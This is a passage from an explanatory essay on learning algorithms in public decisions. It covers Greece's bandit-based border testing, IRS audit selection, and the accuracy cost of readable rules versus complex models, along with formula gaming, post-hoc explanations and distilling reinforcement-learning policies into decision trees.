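$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{S_0+n+1}},$$

which shrinks as tests accumulate. The algorithm then gives each country an index of $\hat r + 2s$, roughly the highest rate that the evidence still makes plausible. (The Greek system used a more elaborate index built from the same two ingredients.)

| | Country A | Country B |
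|---|---|---|
| Tests in the last 14 days | 900 | 50 |
| Positive results | 28 | 1 |
| Estimated rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.54 points | 1.14 points |
| Index | 4.1% | 4.3% |

A greedy controller, which always picks the option that looks best now, would use all 100 tests on A. The bandit algorithm tests B first because B has the higher index.

Laboratories take up to two days to return a result, so the controller provisionally records the expected one, 0.02 of a positive. This leaves B's estimate at 2 per cent but makes it slightly more certain. After 31 such tests, B's index has fallen below A's. Most tests then go to A, and the day ends with 63 for A and 37 for B. Exploring is expected to miss 0.37 of an infected traveller, because the 37 tests given to B have a rate one percentage point lower.

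Suppose that two of the 63 tests from A are positive and that the older results still count. If none of the 37 from B are positive, B's index drops to 3.4 per cent and all of the next 100 tests go to A. If three are positive, B's index rises to 5.8 per cent and B gets all 100. The greedy controller would never have found those three positives. B can also get tests again after a bad result, because its index would return to 4.8 per cent if all its results passed the 14-day limit.

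Pencilling in expected results for tests still in the laboratory makes an important difference to who gets tested. Bastani and colleagues compared the Greek algorithm with and without this step on data from 1 September 2020. Without it, the algorithm would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per thousand, but only about 30 per cent of those from a country with 2.89. It would have kept ordering tests for information that tests already in the laboratory were about to provide.

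Other bandit algorithms explore by chance. In Thompson sampling, the algorithm draws one random value for each option from that option's range of plausible values and picks the option with the highest draw. Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, used this method to send a mobile COVID-19 testing team to libraries in Columbus, Ohio, in September 2021. The first of the four libraries they list as the algorithm's choices had the lowest assumed infection rate, 5.5 per cent, although two others were at 10 per cent. Any explanation of that choice would have to include the random draw.

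### Greece, summer 2020

The Greek system, nicknamed Eva, ran from 6 August 2020 until about the end of October at all 40 of the country's points of entry. Each travelling household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' age groups and sex. About 41,800 households a day submitted the form in August and September. Greece could test only about a sixth of arrivals, so each morning Eva calculated how many tests each type of traveller would get at each point of entry. Travellers selected for testing isolated for a day or two until their results came back, and Eva used those results in its next estimates.

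*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani et al., *Nature*, September 2021) estimates that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have in August and September 2020. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when there were fewer travellers, so Greece could test a larger share of them and it mattered less whom it chose.

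Random testing is a weak baseline because it uses no information. At the time, other European countries were setting their border rules by published figures such as cases per head. Compared with policies that allocated the same number of tests by each country's cases, deaths or proportion of positive tests, Eva found between 1.25 and 1.45 times as many infections in the peak season, and between 1.09 and 1.14 times as many in October. The published figures typically lagged Eva's border data by about nine days, and models that used only these figures were barely better than guessing at telling high-risk countries from low-risk ones.

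Bastani and colleagues attribute the whole gain over these policies to learning from recent test results. They are probably right, but that doesn't establish that Greece needed a bandit algorithm. A clerk following a written rule could also have allocated border tests according to the past two weeks' results, and none of the four comparisons includes such a rule. The evidence for using recent results is therefore stronger than the evidence for exploration, which means testing some travelers partly to learn more about infection rates.

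The developers turned down a more complex method because they wanted officials to be able to follow the estimates. They trained a gradient boosted machine, which adds up many small decision trees, on 67,154 records, then added one invented positive case from a single country. The estimate for one unrelated country fell by 81 per cent and another rose by 504 per cent. An epidemiologist who saw such jumps on a dashboard would reasonably stop trusting it. With Eva's formula, one more positive case raises the estimate for its own country and, when there are many types of traveller, should not lower the estimate for any other. Eva could also have split travellers by age or sex, but the data never justified this, so officials saw a list of countries and a few regions that they could check against other sources.

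Some officials thought the exploration tests were wasteful. The team persuaded them with a chart of each type's estimated rate and margin of error. Officials could see from it that a country with a moderate rate but a very wide margin might be dangerous. Bastani and colleagues credit this openness with building trust across ministries. They were well placed to judge because they met the government's experts twice a week, but they did not measure the effect.

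Eva decided on its own whom to test, but it only advised officials on whether to require a negative test from everyone travelling from a particular country, because they wanted to weigh other factors. It stopped running when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown. The team published the code so that other countries could adapt it, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

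### Collecting tax and measuring what is missing

A border officer wants to find infections, while a tax authority wants to find unpaid tax and also has to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally done these two jobs separately. It collects money by auditing returns that look suspicious and measures the gap by auditing a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year.

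Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both maximize reward and produce population estimates. They had the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew what an audit of each return would find. In their simulation, an algorithm chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

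Greedy selection makes the second job harder. A model that mostly sees the returns it expected to be bad gets a distorted picture of the rest. The remedy is to give every return some chance of an audit, a larger one if it looks suspicious, and to record that chance. Suppose there are 1,000 returns. The agency audits half of the 100 suspicious ones and finds $2,000 missing on each, and audits one in 30 of the other 900 and finds $100 on each. Its 80 audits turn up $103,000, an average of $1,287.50, which would put the gap at almost $1.3 million if the audited returns were typical. But each suspicious return in the sample stands for two, and each ordinary one for 30, so the right sum is

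$$50 \times 2{,}000 \times 2 \;+\; 30 \times 100 \times 30 = 290{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

This weighting gives the correct answer on average, whatever the model believes about the returns it didn't choose.

| How the algorithm chose audits | Tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
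| Greedy, with a tenth at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Known chances, higher for suspicious returns | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first three methods found about the same amount of tax, given the margins of error. Henderson and colleagues had expected the gains from exploration to outweigh its losses, as they usually do in theory, and were surprised that the greedy method did so well. They suggest that tax returns vary so much from year to year that even a greedy algorithm keeps coming across new kinds. They warn that this might not hold in a larger population.

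The benefit of exploration here was therefore an unbiased estimate, but its spread of 31 per cent means that it could easily be a third too high or too low. The greedy method's estimate was typically off by less, about 19 per cent, counting both bias and spread. Henderson and colleagues still call biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, and federal guidance from 2018 asked agencies for unbiased ones. This preference makes sense because spread shrinks as the number of audits grows, and the IRS carries out far more than 600. Bias can persist however many audits there are, and nobody can tell how large it is without a random sample for comparison.

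The study used old records, and according to the paper, the IRS would not use its models directly to pick anyone for audit, although it was using the findings to improve its methods. By 2024 the IRS was piloting an AI method for choosing its research audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the agency had not finished documenting how the models worked or how it had set their risk levels. The IRS had completed most of this documentation by August 2025, but work on a procedure for validating the models had been on hold since at least May because of competing priorities.

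The models that pick ordinary audits are further from learning as they go. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined three AI projects for selecting returns. Their models look for unusual patterns in current returns and do not use the results of past audits. The IRS also had no process for checking whether the models did better than the methods they replaced. It agreed to start using audit results and measuring performance, if staffing allowed.

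### Where governments have let a controller learn

Eva and the Columbus libraries are real deployments of reinforcement learning, broadly defined to include bandit algorithms. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on running health services with reinforcement learning has grown rapidly, but some of the work on larger decisions has stayed in simulation. For example, in *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning*, Kao, Chu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to balance disease control against economic activity in a computer model of Tokyo, Osaka, Okinawa and Hokkaido.

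Border testing suits a learning controller unusually well. Greece carried out thousands of tests a day, each gave a clear result within two days, and a wasted test did little harm. A government can try far fewer lockdowns, and the effects of each take weeks to see.

Home visits fall somewhere in between. The office makes 100 a week, but an emergency admission may come a month after the visit. The outcome is also harder to interpret than a test that shows whether a traveller is infected. If Mrs Lind gets a visit and stays out of hospital, nobody knows whether the visit helped or she would have been fine anyway. The office could learn whether visits help only by comparing many people who got them with similar people who did not.

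### Treating like cases differently

Suppose the office keeps 95 visits for the people with the highest risk scores and assigns the other five by lottery to people further down the list, to find out whether the score is missing anyone. The person ranked 96th now goes without a visit, while someone ranked 1,400th may get one. Two people with identical files at rank 1,400 may be treated differently, and no one could tell why from reading their files.

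Scarcity alone can also lead an agency to treat similar people differently. Eva selected some travellers from a country for testing but not others from the same flight, and any office with more equally strong claims than it can visit has to choose among them somehow. Exploration adds a reason for choosing someone that has nothing to do with that person. An honest taxpayer can spend weeks answering a random audit whose benefit goes to the agency and later taxpayers. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, 53 per cent of randomly selected audits found almost nothing, compared with 37 per cent under greedy selection.

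An auditor can check a lottery with known chances more exactly than almost any other decision. If the office records each person's chance beforehand and nobody can rig the draw, an auditor can recalculate the chances and run the draw again. Favouritism would also show up across many cases. If 400 people each had a one in ten chance, about 40 should be chosen, give or take six, so a total of 75 would mean something was wrong. An auditor can't make this comparison when an official picks people on a hunch, because there are no recorded chances to compare the results with.

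An auditor can also use the recorded chances to estimate how a different rule would have performed, without trying it on anyone. The comparison between Eva and random testing used this method, with the same weighting as in the tax example. The method works only if everyone had some chance of selection, because a group that is never tested or visited provides no evidence. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a survey of such algorithms in law and public policy, points out that they can help to uncover harms as well as cause them. If the office visits only people with high scores, it will not find out that its score overlooks people whose hospital reports discharges late, but five random visits a week might eventually reveal this.

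None of this gives the person ranked 96th a reason she would accept. She can verify that the office ran the lottery fairly, but that doesn't help her argue that she needed a visit more than the winner did. She objects to holding a lottery at all, and somebody has to defend that decision in public before the first draw. The decision is easier to defend if the five visits are extra ones, paid for as research, so that nobody loses a visit because of them. It is also easier to defend when people have less to lose, since a traveller whom Eva tested in order to learn lost a day or two of a holiday, while a family refused welfare for the same reason might go without food.

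## How much performance does a readable rule give up?

Organisers told the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry that the system without explanations was the most accurate of the three. A public body has to find out whether such a system would be more accurate on its own cases, and by how much. Comparing a new model with the rule it would replace isn't enough, because the old rule may do badly for other reasons, such as using too little information or relying on numbers that somebody guessed. An office can correct both faults and keep the rule readable, so only the performance gap that remains afterwards is due to readability.

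### An early measurement

Those who share Cynthia Rudin's preference for readable models point to cases where simple models do as well as complex ones. Babic and Cohen (2023) answer that a readable model is sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would still rather face that loss openly than rely on post hoc explanations.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this loss in public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained three types of complex model and four types of readable model on two datasets. The models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail, and which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, to help tax assessors decide which houses to examine. In both cases the best complex model classified 89 per cent of the records correctly and the best readable one 88 per cent.

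Assessors can't inspect every house, so Bell and colleagues also took the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest and measured precision, the share of these flagged cases that the model had flagged correctly. For the pupils, the best complex and best readable models tied at 77 per cent. For the houses, the best complex model reached 85 per cent and the best readable one 78 per cent. An office that inspected 5,000 flagged houses would waste 350 more inspections with the readable model. Overall accuracy obscures this gap because it also counts thousands of cheap houses that almost any model gets right. Two of the three complex models did no better on the houses than a single decision tree, so complexity alone didn't produce the gain.

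Bell and colleagues also asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and name its most important input. On average, participants did no better with readable models and found those models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree simply named the question at the top as the most important input. These results should worry anyone designing a screen for caseworkers, but they matter less for an inspector, who has to reproduce decisions exactly and can spend longer than the roughly ten minutes participants took.

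### Ranking Danish students

A later study used far more data and examined a real policy, Danish university admissions. Denmark ranks most applicants to a university programme by their average school grade, although applicants can also ask staff to assess them individually. Between 25 and 30 per cent of students drop out. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict who would finish, using the records of 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016, and tested them on 47,404 students from 2017.

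Each ranking was scored by its AUC, the chance that it places a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout. Suppose a model gives three graduates scores of 90, 70 and 40, and two dropouts scores of 60 and 30. The graduate has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a graduate and a dropout, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A random ranking would average 50 per cent.

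The simplest model tested was logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability. The most complex was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It had 26 million adjustable numbers and processed each student's grades as a sequence.

| Information used | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade and study programme | 64.4% | 63.8% |
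| Detailed school grades and study programme | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| All of that plus family background, applications and staff assessments | 69.4% | 70.3% |

No model reached more than 64.6 per cent with the average grade and the programme alone. With detailed grades, logistic regression gains almost four points over that figure and the transformer gains five. With only the average grade, the transformer did slightly worse than logistic regression. The weakness of the existing ranking is therefore that it reduces a whole school record to one number, which a readable model doesn't have to do.

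The logistic regression is readable in a weaker sense than the visiting office's points rule. It has separate weights for course averages and for study programmes, so nobody could apply it in their head, as they could the points rule. But an official could still print out what each grade added to an applicant's score, and the applicant could check the sum with a calculator.

Nielsen and colleagues then simulated a recent policy that cut university intake by about 10 per cent. They removed the lowest-ranked tenth of each programme's students, 4,025 people in all, and counted how many of those had graduated. The existing rankings would have turned away 2,281 future graduates, logistic regression 1,904 and the transformer 1,768.

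They value each graduate at about $230,000 in extra tax revenue, using the lowest estimate they had of what a degree adds to income. The 377 graduates saved by logistic regression would then bring in $86 million for each year's intake. Setting up the system would cost about $1 million, and running it $16.6 million a year. Economists compare policies like this by the marginal value of public funds:

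$$\text{MVPF} = \frac{\text{benefit to the people affected}}{\text{net cost to the government}}.$$

Here the new revenue is larger than the spending, so the net cost is negative, and by convention the ratio counts as infinite.

Nearly all of the running cost, $15.6 million, is the value of the graduates who would be lost when officials overrode the system. Nielsen and colleagues took the override rate from a study of bail judges and call the result very uncertain. The revenue figure is also uncertain because it depends on the assumptions that students who lose a place don't find one on another programme, and that a degree is worth as much to students near the bottom of the ranking as to others.

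The study also can't show how well the models would rank rejected applicants, because nobody knows whether those people would have graduated. The EU's AI Act treats admissions systems as high-risk. Nielsen and colleagues believe logistic regression could be made to comply but are unsure about the transformer, because methods for explaining such networks give inconsistent results.

### A rule for catching fish

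The readable model in Denmark gained from better information, and fishing limits show how much a rule can gain from better numbers. In Alberta, Canada, managers set a yearly catch limit for walleye, a popular sport fish, at about 30 lakes with a special licence scheme. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, simulated a lake where the fish normally breed at a modest rate but produce 10 to 30 times as many young in about one year in 40.

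The Canadian government recommends a written rule with three numbers. Let $B$ be the weight of fish found in a survey, in kilograms per hectare, and $U$ the share of catchable fish that anglers may take that year. Then

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } B < X_1,\\[4pt] Y \times \dfrac{B - X_1}{X_2 - X_1} & \text{if } X_1 \le B \le X_2,\\[8pt] Y & \text{if } B > X_2. \end{cases}$$

Below the lower threshold $X_1$ nobody may fish. Above the upper threshold $X_2$ the catch rate stays at its maximum, $Y$, and between the two it rises in a straight line. The default settings for this lake are $X_1 = 0.725$, $X_2 = 1.451$ and $Y = 0.132$. If the survey finds 1.2 kilograms per hectare, the catch rate is

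$$0.132 \times \frac{1.2 - 0.725}{1.451 - 0.725} = 0.086,$$

or 8.6 per cent.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a computer to search for values of the three numbers that would maximise the total catch. The search gave $X_1 = 0.422$, $X_2 = 2.132$ and $Y = 0.633$. With these values, the same survey result would allow a catch of 29 per cent. The tuned rule is as easy to read as the default, since only the numbers have changed.

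They also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning. One network set the catch rate from the survey weight alone, and another also used the average weight of a fish. The simplest policy they tried was a constant catch rate. They scored each policy on three objectives: the total catch; a steady catch, for which one very good year counts for less than several decent ones; and trophy fishing, for which only fish older than ten years count. The scores below are averages over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each and are comparable only within a column.

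| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Constant catch rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Same rule as the default, tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, survey weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, survey weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Tuning the written rule raised its total-catch score by about 11 per cent, or 24 points, and replacing it with a network added nothing. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues treat most of the total-catch scores as ties because they differ by less than the spread between individual simulations. But that spread mostly reflects luck with the breeding years. With 500 simulations, a difference between two average scores is reliable to within about three points, so the gain from tuning is real, though the tuned rule's small lead over the networks may be due to chance.

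For a steady catch, even the constant rate did as well as anything else. The network with the extra measurement did worse, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect it reacted to errors in the measured fish weights.

Trophy fishing is the exception. The network that used the average fish weight scored 32 per cent more than the best written policy. After a big breeding year, it stopped fishing until the young fish had grown large, then took about 75 per cent of the catchable fish in a short burst. It needed the average weight to do this, because many small fish can weigh as much in total as a few big ones. The other network, which didn't have that measurement, scored only 93, so most of the advantage seems to come from the measurement.

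Montealegre-Mora and colleagues didn't test a written rule that used both measurements, such as one that closes the lake while the average fish is below a certain weight. A person can describe the network's main strategy in a sentence, so such a rule might recover much of the gain. Another option is to convert the network itself into a small decision tree. The written rules they did test could probably have done better at trophy fishing. A constant catch rate is the three-number rule with both thresholds set to zero, so a fully tuned rule should score at least 96. The search tried only 70 settings and evidently missed the best ones.

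All of these policies were tested in the same simulated lake in which the computer had tuned them. A real lake would differ from the simulation in unknown ways, which could make the tuned rule perform worse, as well as the networks.

### When the gap is small, and when it matters anyway

Readable rules tend to lose little performance when the records consist of a moderate number of meaningful facts and the outcome depends on many things nobody recorded. For example, whether a student finishes a degree depends partly on illness, money and friends. School grades contain little information about these, and a more complex model can't supply what is missing.

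A readable rule is likely to give up more performance when the useful information is in scans or free text, because nobody can write down in advance which patterns to look for. The loss can also be large when the rule leaves out a measurement that the learned controller uses, as in trophy fishing, or when an office acts only on the highest-ranked cases, as with the houses.

Even a small average gap can affect many people. The transformer beats logistic regression by only 1.1 points of AUC, but in the Danish simulation that meant 136 more graduates a year, worth about $31 million in revenue, which could fund a good deal of auditing. One percentage point of accuracy amounts to 52 visits a year for the visiting office, which makes 5,200, and 10,000 decisions for a national agency that makes a million.

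An average gap also shows little about who is affected. The two Danish models each reject 4,025 students, and at least 136 of the names on the two lists must differ. The real number could be much higher, because equally accurate models can produce different results for many individuals.

The readable model could match the transformer if enough applicants used the printed calculation to correct their records. It would wrongly turn away 1,904 future graduates, some of whom might spot a missing grade and have it corrected. To close the gap, such corrections would have to give about 7 per cent of them places that would otherwise go to students who drop out. That is a lot to expect in Denmark, where the records are exceptionally clean, but it is more plausible for an agency whose data are as bad as those behind the South African grant.

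### What people do with a published rule

People may also change their behaviour to suit a rule once they know it. This problem comes from disclosure rather than readability, since an organisation can publish a learned score or hide a points rule, but a short rule is easier to learn and exploit.

Colombia used a poverty score to decide who was eligible for many welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Hiding the formula from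 the public would not have prevented this, since the officials had it. But the fixed threshold made the cheating easy to detect, because honest scores would not cluster on one side of it.

The same three researchers tested a remedy in a field experiment, described most fully in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They gave 1,557 people in Nairobi an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone whose phone use resembled, for example, that of a high earner. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and an interactive calculator that showed what they would earn. In an example of the wording from a 2026 appendix to the paper, the app subtracted one shilling for every ten texts sent and added five for every ten calls made.

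To predict how people would game a formula, the researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change. Suppose a formula pays $\beta$ shillings for each extra call, and making $d$ extra calls is a nuisance worth $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$ shillings, so that each further call is more bother than the last. The person gains

$$\beta d - \tfrac{1}{2} c d^2,$$

which is greatest when $d = \beta / c$. The standard formula for spotting high earners paid 0.625 shillings per call, and the estimated $c$ for calls was 0.48, so people should make about 1.3 more calls a week. It deducted 0.395 shillings for each text sent. Texting habits are much easier to change, with a $c$ of 0.035, so people should send about 11 fewer.

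If everyone had reacted in the same way, the researchers could have corrected for it by adjusting the basic payment. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so the payments came to depend partly on skill at gaming.

The remedy is to allow for this when choosing the weights. A standard method fits the formula to people's ordinary behaviour, $x$, while the robust method fits it to their expected behaviour once they know the formula, which is $x + \beta/c$ for a single habit. For high earners, the robust method cut the deduction per text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 shillings and left most of the weight on calls. No formula of either type used more than three habits, so all were readable and the experiment measured only the performance lost to disclosure.

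| Typical error in the payment | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. The robust formula, when disclosed, had an error 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret standard formula, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. (The figure was about 8 per cent in the 2020 version of the study.) Robust weights therefore removed more than half of the increase in error caused by disclosure.

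These percentages may not carry over to a welfare programme. Phone use was a weak guide to income, and a family that could lose its benefits has much more reason to game a formula than someone who could earn $10. However, participants' gaming reduced accuracy less than the researchers' model had predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard formula.

Refitting a model to new data, the usual response to gaming, can make things worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a score that its owner refitted each time people adapted to it. Each new version fitted the latest data well, but people then adapted to that version too. After 1,000 rounds the score was still alternating between two bad formulas, and its squared error in use was at least 1,100, compared with 7 for a robust formula that never changed. Björkegren and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to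 show how severe the problem can be. Still, if an office refits its risk score every Sunday, the score could look accurate in every test while the office keeps making poor decisions.

Secrecy also does not protect a formula for long. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. A public body in the EU must explain individual automated decisions, and anyone who collects enough of these explanations can reconstruct much of the rule.

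Inputs that are hard to fake are safer. If the visiting office dropped its points for unanswered calls, nobody could get a visit by ignoring the phone, and only people who live alone and have recently left hospital would qualify. But the office would miss a woman who lives alone and didn't answer because she had fallen.

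## Can a learned controller be made readable?

Instead of going back to a points rule, an office with an accurate but unreadable score could train a readable model to copy the score and use the copy, or keep the score and attach an explanation to each decision. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the office should use a model people can read when a decision can seriously harm someone.

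### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Most researchers use "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so an explanation that people use alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the visiting office's score 90 per cent of the time would misstate it for 200 of the office's 2,000 clients.

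The office could find those 200 by running both models on every file. It would have more trouble noticing when both models give the same result for different reasons. Some American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the records, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't.

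Complicated scores are also prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these answers, about 73 per cent of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida records. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models perform on the same task. This requirement seems easy to defend, because without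 that comparison a council can't know what it would gain by accepting an unreadable model.

Rudin's argument about imperfect imitations doesn't apply to every explanation. If the office reruns its score and tells Mrs Lind that a discharge six days later would have qualified her, that is exactly true, but it describes only one decision. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person, and that such statements leave out facts that aren't in the database.

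Others defend explanations that imitate a model imperfectly. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that scientists learn much from simplified models that are literally false. They cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions using an AI. Highlighting the areas that had influenced the AI made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate, because they could better tell when to overrule it. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation gives the kind of reasons people give for their own actions and helps them track how the system behaves.

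The evidence from medicine is a weak guide to what would help Mrs Lind. The radiologists could check the highlighted area against the X-ray, and they wanted the same result as the hospital. Mrs Lind can't inspect the score, and the office that explains why she was refused may also have to defend that decision.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, share Rudin's distrust of imitations but doubt that readable models can handle text and images. They would ask for a justification of how a system distributes benefits and harms. In one of their examples, a fully transparent rule allocates donor organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule would rightly make people trust it less, but someone had to be able to read the rule to find the flaw.

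### Copying a network into a tree

If a good enough imitation could replace the original, an office might build one for that purpose. Engineers call this distillation. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Take a neural network that reinforcement learning has already trained to perform well. This is the teacher.
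2. Run the teacher in a simulation and record each situation it meets and the action it takes.
3. Fit a small model, such as a decision tree, to predict the action from the situation. This is the student.
4. Let the student act in the simulation, and record what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new student to all of them, and repeat from step 4 a set number of times.

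Without steps 4 and 5, the student has no example to follow after its own first mistake. For example, if the teacher never leaves a frail person unvisited for two months, its records contain nobody in that position. In the benchmark, students trained with these steps generally did better than those that only copied the teacher's own runs.

A variant gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. The weight of a situation $s$ is

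$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the teacher expects from there and $Q(s,a)$ is what it expects if it takes action $a$ first. If the worst choice would cost 10 points for one client and half a point for another, the first record counts 20 times as much.

Kohler and colleagues print one small program for a car that is stuck in a valley and too weak to drive straight out. From the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, the program calculates three sums and takes the action with the largest:

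$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}&\quad 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{coast:}&\quad -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}&\quad -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $p=-0.5$, a car moving right at 0.02 gets sums of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the sums are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the program pushes left. The program mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which rocks it up the slope. Anyone can check a decision with a calculator, but seeing the strategy in the coefficients takes some work.

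The benchmark covered about 40,000 such students, including trees with 4 to 128 nodes, linear formulas and very small networks. On simple control tasks they almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games they did worse on average, even with the best distillation method. Some fairly readable programs could play Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state of the game, but none reached the target score in Seaquest, which takes 180 numbers to describe. No type of student was best on every task. The best balance of score and readability came from a small network in a lunar landing task and from a tree in Pong.

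Kohler and colleagues measured readability by a program's running time and size, so no one had to read the programs. These measures are sensible for comparing thousands of programs, but they don't show whether an office's caseworkers would understand the result.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) examined what happens as a tree shrinks. They began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where each action is stored. On most of their ten tasks, these trees scored about as well as the networks they copied, but on two simulated robots that had to run or walk, they scored 44 and 54 per cent lower. In one lunar landing task, the tree outscored its network, 233 to 149, possibly because the network had fitted its training too closely.

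The pruning method that usually worked best counts how often the simulation reaches each branch, removes the least used ones and runs the tree again. It keeps a cut only if the score stays above a limit. These are some of the results for another version of the landing task, in which a score of 200 counts as success:

| Leaves | Average score | Share of the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 89.8% |
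| 654 | 219 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 164 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 138 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves kept more of the score than the one with 116, so the loss doesn't rise steadily as the tree gets smaller. Scores varied widely between landings, so the best result among many tree sizes will be partly due to luck. An office should test its chosen tree again on new cases.

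Anyone who prunes a decision tree should also check which branches were removed. The least used branches deal with unusual people, such as a man who came home after 30 years abroad, and removing his branch would hardly change an average score. Ringer and Tokic's method records every accepted cut and its measured effect, so an auditor could review the cuts.

If the office then uses the tree to make its decisions, the tree's steps are the true explanation, because nothing else determines the outcome. An evenly balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions per decision. Mrs Lind could follow her own path through it, although nobody could take in the whole tree.

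### Learning the rules directly

An office can also skip the network. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must correct at least one case in a hundred to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

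CORELS learns to predict from past records. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, learn rule lists for control by trial and error. Their program starts with random lists, tries them out, and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones, with a penalty for length. The user can fix the number of rules in advance. On three toy control tasks the lists performed comparably to neural networks. (Other systems leave the rules to people and learn only which one to apply as conditions change.)

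### Similar rules, different behaviour

If the tree loses too much, an office might keep the network in charge and use extracted rules only to describe it. A test by Liu gives a reason for caution. Liu separately trained eight networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, a toy control problem with two actions, left and right. He divided each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into four ranges, giving 256 combinations. An action became the rule for a combination if the network had taken it there at least eight times and at least 70 per cent of the time.

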